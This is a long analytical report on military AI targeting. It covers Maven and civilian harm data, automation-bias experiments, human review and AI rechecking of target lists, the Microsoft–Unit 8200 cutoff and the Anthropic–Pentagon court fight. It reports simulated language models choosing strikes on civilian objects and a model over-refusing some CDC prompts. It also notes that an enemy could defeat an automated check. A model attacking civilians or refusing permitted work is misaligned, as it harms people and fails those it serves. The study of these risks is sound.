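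The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but this increase could be due to chance. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur roughly a quarter of the time. The number of strikes rose far too much for chance to explain, but there is a strong alternative explanation besides AI.

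In March 2017, President Trump signed a directive that designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". For most of President Obama's time in office, the military could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States. The directive let the military kill anyone it judged to be a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Shabibi's study acknowledges this change and lists others. The military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

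All of this would probably have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without Maven. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the timing of an increase could partly show which was responsible. If strikes had already increased by the summer of 2017, the new rules would be the more likely cause. A jump in early 2018 would point more toward Maven, though not conclusively. The published totals include those nine months in the "before" period, so they cannot separate the two effects.

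Maven might also have caused harm by making more strikes possible. It is meant in part to find more targets and speed up their approval, so it could raise the number of civilian deaths without making any single strike less accurate. Bot Mutiny quotes the study as saying that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, gives the order of events accurately, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The study's other main finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is better supported. However, the lack of evidence doesn't rule out a benefit, since deaths might have risen even further without Maven.

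### Barisha and al-Qaim

On the October 2019 night when American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, a 35-year-old laborer named Barakat and two friends were riding home through the Syrian village of Barisha after work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound, about 300 meters away, and the people watching had missed their vehicle. Maven's software detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. Shabibi's account draws on Barakat's interview with NPR and Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, which revealed the software's role.

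The US military rejected Barakat's claim that he and his friends were civilians harmed by the strike, and it never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person misjudged who was inside and what they intended. But without the software, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there. A perfectly accurate detector can therefore contribute to civilian deaths if it shows people more possible targets than they have time to understand. The same detection would have protected the soldiers if the vehicle had been carrying fighters, which is why the military wants the capability.

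In a second case, the link to AI is much less certain. In February 2024, American aircraft carried out 85 strikes in one night on Iran-backed groups in Iraq and Syria. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, went outside after hearing a noise in the sky. A missile destroyed the car beside him and killed him. A military official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped choose targets for the operation. The military acknowledged that the strike had probably killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence.

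Human rights researchers think al-Rawi may be the first known civilian to die in a strike for which officials mentioned AI support, according to *Проект Maven*, a summary of the case on the Latvian news site Press.lv. But the military also said it could not tell whether it had used AI in that strike. If it does not record which strikes involved the software, it cannot work out, even internally, whether those strikes harm more civilians than others.

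### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

Without such records, press reports often cite Maven's accuracy in recognizing objects. The figure they usually give, about 60 percent, dates from 2024 or earlier, although Military Times repeated it in March 2026 in an article about Minab. Manson's book gives older figures for the first generation of models, which were right less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Developers first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia but, as Bot Mutiny notes, The Intercept does not say that these results apply there.

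The numbers suggest an improvement between about 2017 and 2024, but they come from different tests and do not form a series. No newer overall result appears to be public, so the 60 percent figure is weak evidence about the version of Maven used in the Iran war.

A single percentage also mixes errors with different consequences. If one model is shown 100 tanks and misses 40, and another is shown 100 farm trucks and labels 40 as tanks, both are right 60 percent of the time, but the first lets enemy tanks escape while the second puts farmers on a target list. Estimating the risk to civilians requires the rate at which a model labels farm trucks as tanks and the number of farm trucks in the area. The number of trucks matters for the same reason that the number of civilians mattered in the scoring of phone users in Pakistan.

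The figure is almost irrelevant to Minab. Nobody has reported that Maven misidentified an image of the school as a barracks. The building was on the target list because of a database entry, and even perfect recognition of tanks would not have changed that entry. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge of the strike but told Military Times that it was almost certainly an attack on given coordinates.

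### The evidence that AI reduces harm

Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but it gave Airwars and The Intercept no figures to support this. The record of the people AI would assist is a better argument for using it.

A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that in the mid-2010s, American targeting data for places such as Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. A similar effort to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea began in 2017 and took more than a year. At the pace of the campaign against Iran, people cannot recheck every record shortly before a strike, but software could do much of the checking by comparing each record with recent images and public maps. Some targeting experts hope for such software, and in June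 2026 the Pentagon announced a similar project using AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

False alarms also do much less harm when AI checks a target list for civilian sites than when it lists suspected militants. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes ten civilian sites, and a checking program catches eight of them but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other 990. It flags about 58 targets, of which only eight, or 14 percent, are civilian. That proportion would be terrible for a program that decides whom to bomb, but here a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time or delays a strike, and the eight correct flags could prevent the bombing of a school.

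The rechecking functions that Palantir added to Maven after Minab have reportedly caught some anomalies. This is the most direct evidence that AI can prevent a wrong strike, but it is thin because it comes from one unnamed person, who did not say how many anomalies the functions caught, whether any was a civilian site or how many wrong targets they missed. The checks also help only if commanders act on them. According to CNN, the targeting system already had warnings about old data before the war, and commanders overrode them.

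Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which sometimes cause terrible accidents but, he argues, have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison is useful mainly for showing what data is needed. Car operators count miles and crashes, and their results can be compared with those of human drivers on the same roads. Militaries have not published usable equivalents of either figure. Albergotti also concedes that AI allows many more strikes. Cars mostly avoid this complication, since replacing a human driver with software need not put more cars on the road. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Semafor that there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short the human review.

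### A comparison that would settle it

The question has two parts that need different tests. The first is whether people choose targets more accurately with the software than without it. A military could test this without carrying out any strikes. It would give two groups of analysts the same few thousand old target records, all with a true status it has since established, and include known mistakes such as Minab. The groups would have the same training and the same amount of time, but only one would use Maven. The testers would count how many civilian sites each group approved and how many real targets it rejected. Running the test once with a few minutes per target and once with a few hours would show whether the software makes up for having less time.

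The Pentagon could run a simpler test almost at once by putting the February 28 target list through the checks that Palantir has added since. If the program flagged the school and 30 other entries, that would be good evidence that it would have helped. If it flagged the school and 600 other targets, commanders in a hurry would probably have overridden it. No result of such a test is public.

The second part is whether AI leads to more or fewer civilian deaths once armies start using it. To answer this, researchers would need a log of which strikes used which tools, and investigations of civilian harm by people outside the unit that attacked. They cannot answer it with laboratory tests, because the software also changes how many strikes an army carries out. The fairest comparison would be between units that received the software at different times while fighting under the same rules, which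 would avoid the main weakness of the Somalia study. Researchers would also have to count deaths both per strike and in total, since AI could lower deaths per strike and still raise the total.

If the risk of harming civilians rose from 14 to 20 percent with the software, about the change in Somalia, researchers would need roughly 600 strikes with it and 600 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Airwars had 217 altogether. The Iran war had more than enough strikes, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there. That leaves hardly any strikes without it to compare. To find out whether its next tool protects civilians, a military would have to plan the comparison before every unit has the tool.

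## Can the person who approves a strike catch the machine's errors?

Until a military runs such a comparison, it will usually point to the person who approves each strike as the safeguard. That person is a check only if they stop some of the wrong targets that the software lets through. To do that, they need time to look, information that the machine did not supply, the skill to interpret it and the freedom to refuse. Having three of the four may not be enough. A skilled analyst who has an hour to look and is free to refuse will still approve a strike on a school if every available record lists it as a barracks.

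### What an approver needs

If six people each work ten hours to review 1,000 targets, they have an average of 3.6 minutes per target. That is enough time to open a recent image and read the database entry, but probably not to find out who wrote the entry and ask them about it. Spending half an hour on each target would require 50 people working the same hours. Officers reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that reports of such quick approvals were likely wrong.

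Reviewers could spend less time on familiar targets, clearing 900 of them in a minute each, which takes 15 hours, and spending 27 minutes on each of the other 100. Choosing those 100 is hard. The Minab school would have looked like an easy case because it was a fixed site that the database had listed as military for years. A team saving its time for doubtful targets might have given it the one-minute check.

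Faster planning makes the shortage worse unless the number of reviewers grows too. The military needed more people to review and approve targets as it gathered more data, according to Lyngaas in the CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. But *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, in International Business Times, reports that Palantir's Shyam Sankar has praised AI for allowing more than twice as many strikes a day with significantly fewer analysts. If half as many analysts handled twice as many strikes, each strike would get a quarter of the analyst time it used to. Some of the lost time was spent copying data between screens, which is no loss, but the public figures don't show how much was spent checking.

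Independent information matters because an approver who reads only the platform's summary can check little more than whether it makes sense. If the target is a building, that information might come from a local map, a recent photograph or a colleague who knows the town.

Competence includes knowing how the software fails. An approver who knows that a camera model does badly in dust will double-check a launcher it identified in a sandstorm. Approvers also need to know what the software doesn't check. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, apparently unaware that it didn't.

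Reviewers are less free to refuse a strike when refusing is harder than approving. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a general who wants the list by midnight, a reviewer with vague doubts has a good reason to approve. Orders can also push reviewers toward approval. Kahn and colleagues point out that if commanders write standing procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault, even if the mistake looks like a reviewer's bias.

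### Experiments with civilians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

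*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest military-themed experiment on these tendencies. About 9,000 adults in nine countries used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which they saw a partly hidden plane for either seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

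Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make some users rely on a system more without teaching them when to doubt it.

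Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, though, since much of the advice was right. The participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone guessing has good reason to listen to advice. The experiment is better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how often it misleads them.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how people respond to unreliable advice from a robot, the first with 135 participants in a laboratory and the second with 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians, heard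 the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random advice does so much harm because the people who receive it are usually right without it. If a person is right 65 percent of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, the robot is wrong in about 65 percent of those disagreements, so deferring to it usually turns a right answer into a wrong one. The robot's script included a warning that it could make mistakes, but participants still rated its ability at this task above their own, at 3.8 compared with 2.9 out of five. A humanlike appearance mattered little, since people deferred in 65 percent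 of disagreements even when the answer came in a plain text box.

Participants who had first answered "civilian" were less likely to change their minds than those who had answered "enemy". This is mildly reassuring, because it means they were somewhat harder to talk into a strike than out of one. But no participant could look at the image again with its symbol, ask anyone else or learn whether the robot had been right in earlier rounds. The experiment therefore shows how people behave without independent information. A commander with a fresh photograph and a lawyer is in a better position. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats.

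### Do trained soldiers do better?

A later study by Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin weakens Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that civilians could stand in for soldiers in their aircraft test. The two had seen no reason why the groups would perform differently. In May 2025 the three researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

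| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of easier rounds in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is more useful for judging a human check because it leaves out rounds in which the machine was right and there was no error to catch. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The cadets were also much better at the task, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as well tested and 4.6 percent when it did not, while the description made little difference to civilians. Taking testing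 into account is only useful if the military tells its officers truthfully how well it has tested a tool.

Military training may explain the cadets' results, but the study cannot prove it, because the civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 percent of rounds. Those figures look too high, because the number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it appears to count as having rejected correct advice.

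The 8.3 percent measured in cadets could be too high or too low for experienced officers on a real targeting staff. It could be too high because officers may have hours to decide and colleagues to consult, while the cadets had seconds, and because officers' mistakes have real consequences. It could be too low because the advice in the experiment was often wrong, which kept the cadets alert. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer may therefore check a target less carefully after a long run of correct ones.

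The experiment also tested only one way of relying too much on a machine, following its bad advice. It could not test the mistake of failing to act because no alert appeared, which is closer to the misplaced reliance on Maven that some officials described at Minab.

Soldiers may defer to advice from people just as readily. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets spent three months working in a command simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the assistant recommended protecting civilians. No group answered three times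 without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But if an officer's view of an acceptable civilian death toll depends on the latest recommendation, whoever writes the system's recommendations has a good deal of influence over the decision.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes a nonmilitary classification task in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. If analysts do the same, a second opinion from someone who has used the targeting software for a year is less independent than it looks.

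Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, which reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. A targeting staff could first show the reviewer a recent, unlabeled image of a site and ask what the place is. A reviewer who has just typed "school" would find it harder to approve it as a naval facility. Nobody appears to have tested this on military targets, and it would take up some of the 3.6 minutes.

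### "Humans make decisions"

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's Military Times article, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses. Two worked for Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, and the others for research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir.

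"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee earlier in the year. "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities, though the department's directive does not require an operator in the loop for each use of force.

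Even if Hegseth is entirely right about who decides, that doesn't answer the witnesses' question, which was whether that person can notice a mistake. By every published account, people approved the target at Minab, which was a school. The Pentagon's position would be much stronger if it published how long reviewers spend on a target, what they can see besides the platform's own summary, and how many nominations they reject. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking, and someone would have to examine a sample of the approved targets to find out which.

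It is also still disputed whether overreliance on AI contributed to the incident at Minab. Sankar has called Bloomberg's account of the unreleased inquiry inaccurate, and a Pentagon spokesperson has said the incident is still under investigation, according to Paro and Yirak in *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight*, a newsletter critical of Palantir.

### Can a second machine do the checking?

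Software could do some of the checking when people are short of time. Palantir is attempting this with new rechecking functions in Maven. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was making civilian protection part of its case to Washington. The functions' value depends on what they compare, and there appears to be no public description of that. Software that compares two entries from the same old database will find typing errors but not a school that both entries list as a barracks. To find the school, it has to consult a source the original analysts did not use.

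Such sources existed for Minab. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Reuters journalists did that scan after the attack, when they knew they were looking for a school, but a program could run the same search for every target without knowing what it would find. Software designed to do this would therefore plausibly have spotted the school, but under the procedure in use at the time, the machine ran a check only after a person became suspicious.

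Some targeting experts would reverse the order and have software compare targets with services such as Google Maps first, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In the earlier example, a program flags 58 of 1,000 targets, including eight of the ten civilian sites on the list. If reviewers spend half of their 60 hours on the flagged targets, each of those gets 31 minutes instead of 3.6, and the other 942 still get almost two minutes each. This uses the same reviewers' time much better, provided they have the authority to remove the civilian sites they find.

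Reviewers are now less likely to find the two civilian sites that the program missed, because they spend less time on them and may take the missing flag to mean that the sites are safe to strike. Public maps are also least complete in poor or closed countries, and an enemy who learned of the check could list a barracks as a school. Reviewers would need to know which sources the program had searched, and whether it had found records that raised no suspicion or no records at all.

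A language model might instead check whether a proposed strike is lawful. The evidence on this is older and less direct. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had language models play the leaders of countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, choosing their actions over several turns. All three models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, attacked civilian objects in some simulations, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. A score for the civilian harm that the models accepted rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them.

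GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, so these figures are poor evidence about the models available in December 2026. The tested models were also general-purpose versions, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a model adapted for military use would behave. They were choosing attacks while playing a head of state, and a model that picks bad targets in that role might still recognize a bad target when asked to review a file. Asking a model for the strongest reason not to strike would be a better use of it than asking it to draft a justification, as Claude reportedly did in Maven.

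The nearly fourfold difference between Llama and Gemini may be more reliable than the scores themselves. It suggests that an approver who is told "AI has reviewed the list" needs to know which model reviewed it and how that model performed on similar cases.

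## How are these systems misused, and can their suppliers prevent it?

A person who approves strikes may catch a mistake, but misuse is harder to stop because it often starts with the people who give the orders. The system's supplier is one of the few outsiders who can object. Microsoft and Anthropic have both objected since 2025, with limited success.

### Lower thresholds, new purposes and wider surveillance

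An army can get more targets by lowering the score at which its system marks someone as a suspect. An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that the army did this with Lavender when it ran short of targets. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, of whom 900 are fighters, and lowering the threshold to 80 adds 1,500 people, half of them fighters. The longer list is only 66 percent accurate, but officers who remember the original test may still call the system 90 percent accurate. Whether this is misuse depends on who approved the change and what they did next. Commanders could defend a lower threshold if analysts then checked the extra names more carefully, but the officer did not mention any such checking.

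People can also use a tool for a job that nobody tested it for. For example, users reportedly relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike, though this looks more like a misunderstanding than deliberate abuse. Deliberate cases are hard to document because armies rarely publish what they tested a tool for.

It is less obvious when surveillance becomes misuse. The law of war forbids armies to attack civilians but lets them gather intelligence about them, so watching civilians is not automatically wrong. But an army that watches everyone may break its own country's law or a supplier's terms. The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the agency relied on did not authorize the program. The agency's SKYNET project used the same kind of data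 to look for couriers in Pakistan.

Linking systems makes these kinds of misuse easier. An officer who wanted to follow a journalist once needed a surveillance team, and a supervisor might have asked what the team was for. If the army already stores everyone's phone records and camera footage, the officer only has to type the journalist's name. Lowering the score needed to put someone on a list means changing one number. The approver's file may show a person's score but not that it was too low for the list a week earlier. Software can record who changed the setting and when, but the record helps only if someone outside the unit reads it.

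### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, for mass surveillance. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, the unit had stored recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and used Microsoft's tools to analyze them. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Cuts Israeli Defence Services Over Gaza Surveillance* adds that the data reportedly supported military operations.

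Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and the company announced a review on August 15. On September 25, its president gave employees the first results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the reviewers had examined only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. They had not opened the Israeli defense ministry's files, because the company promises customers privacy. They still found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

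Billing records can show that a customer stores an enormous amount of data, but not whether the data is intercepted calls or something innocent. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. So although Microsoft's terms banned the practice, they gave the company no way to notice a breach. Employees had also been protesting for months, and some had occupied Smith's office. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, published by AFSC, a Quaker organization that campaigns on the issue, notes that the decision reversed Microsoft's position of a few months earlier.

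Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Reporting excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* says that Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's article, about seven weeks before the cutoff. According to GeekWire, sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's questions about this. There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped after the cutoff.

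### The two limits Anthropic kept

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mainly about what the military might do in the future. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

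That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also thought that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who would have the final say over Claude's use than about a planned operation.

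At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that the threat of exclusion treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the threat of compulsion treated it as essential to national security.

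Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to replace Claude. The attack on Iran began the next day, and several sources told Lyngaas that Claude helped flag potential targets there.

### Two laws and two rulings

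On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged one designation in a California trial court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that openly refusing a contract term is not such a risk. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision.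 On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no law supported the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

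On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in this case is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

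The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law, so the decisions are compatible on that point. But Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington found that it was reacting to a contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the other acts the law lists. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review says the majority's reading could cover a company that updates its software or cuts off customers who don't pay.

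On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In early December the request was still pending, and the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude. Relations had meanwhile improved, and Trump told reporters in November that he had "a lot of respect" for Amodei (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'*).

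### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's argument from democracy is strong, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a software executive. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a company creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the mission depends on. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic offered exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. A crew with a minute to stop a missile cannot wait for that permission. Linked systems make the problem worse, because if every supplier set different limits, planners would have to know whose model had handled each step.

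The argument that Anthropic could sabotage its own product is weaker. In the memo, Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery. The government argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden changes. That could happen, and the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run on each new version might miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. A supplier that objects to some uses may have more reason to interfere, but it is also less likely to surprise anyone because it has announced its objections in advance.

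An "all lawful uses" standard rules out less than it seems to. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for their strikes but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Pentagon policy does not specify how much human judgment they must use. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the current approach to sprinting with scissors and called that the core of the Anthropic fight. Amodei similarly argues that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. An agency may hold more records than its staff could read, and software removes that practical limit without any change in the law.

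Suppliers also know their models' faults. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowing how Claude behaves and fails, not from second-guessing military operations. That knowledge supports the limit on autonomous weapons much better than the one on surveillance. Anthropic's test results can help answer the technical question of whether Claude can reliably tell a fighter from a farmer. But Anthropic has no special authority to decide whether the government should be able to compile a file on every American, which would remain a political question if Claude never made a mistake. Even on weapons, a supplier's knowledge is a better reason for the Pentagon to examine its test results than to give it a veto. However, if the Pentagon ignored the results and Congress set no rule, the supplier's refusal might be the only limit left.

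### What a contract can enforce on a classified network

Anthropic had much less control than Microsoft, because Microsoft ran the computers its customer was using, while Anthropic delivered a model to run on systems that Anthropic cannot access.

| | Microsoft and the Israeli unit | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier read what the customer does? | No, because of its privacy commitments | No, because it has no access |
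| What evidence does it have? | Bills, storage use and its own staff's messages | Mainly what the customer or other contractors tell it |
| Can it stop a use it objects to? | Yes, by disabling the service | No, though it can withhold new models |

On a classified network, a contractual ban depends largely on the customer's honesty. Anthropic could sue over a breach, but it would first have to learn of one, and the evidence would probably be secret. Still, a military lawyer can cite the ban when objecting to a request, and an engineer at another contractor can see from it that the request is prohibited. A clause allowing all lawful uses removes even that protection for anything the law doesn't clearly forbid.

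A supplier could instead train the model to refuse forbidden uses, which requires no access to the network. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude's commercial version refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But a model can refuse a forbidden use only if it can recognize one. A model asked to label the vehicles in an image may be unable to tell whether an analyst will check the labels or a drone will fire on the vehicles. The D.C. Circuit's majority also counted such training as manipulation. If that ruling stands, a supplier could be excluded for using the kind of limit most likely to work on a classified network.

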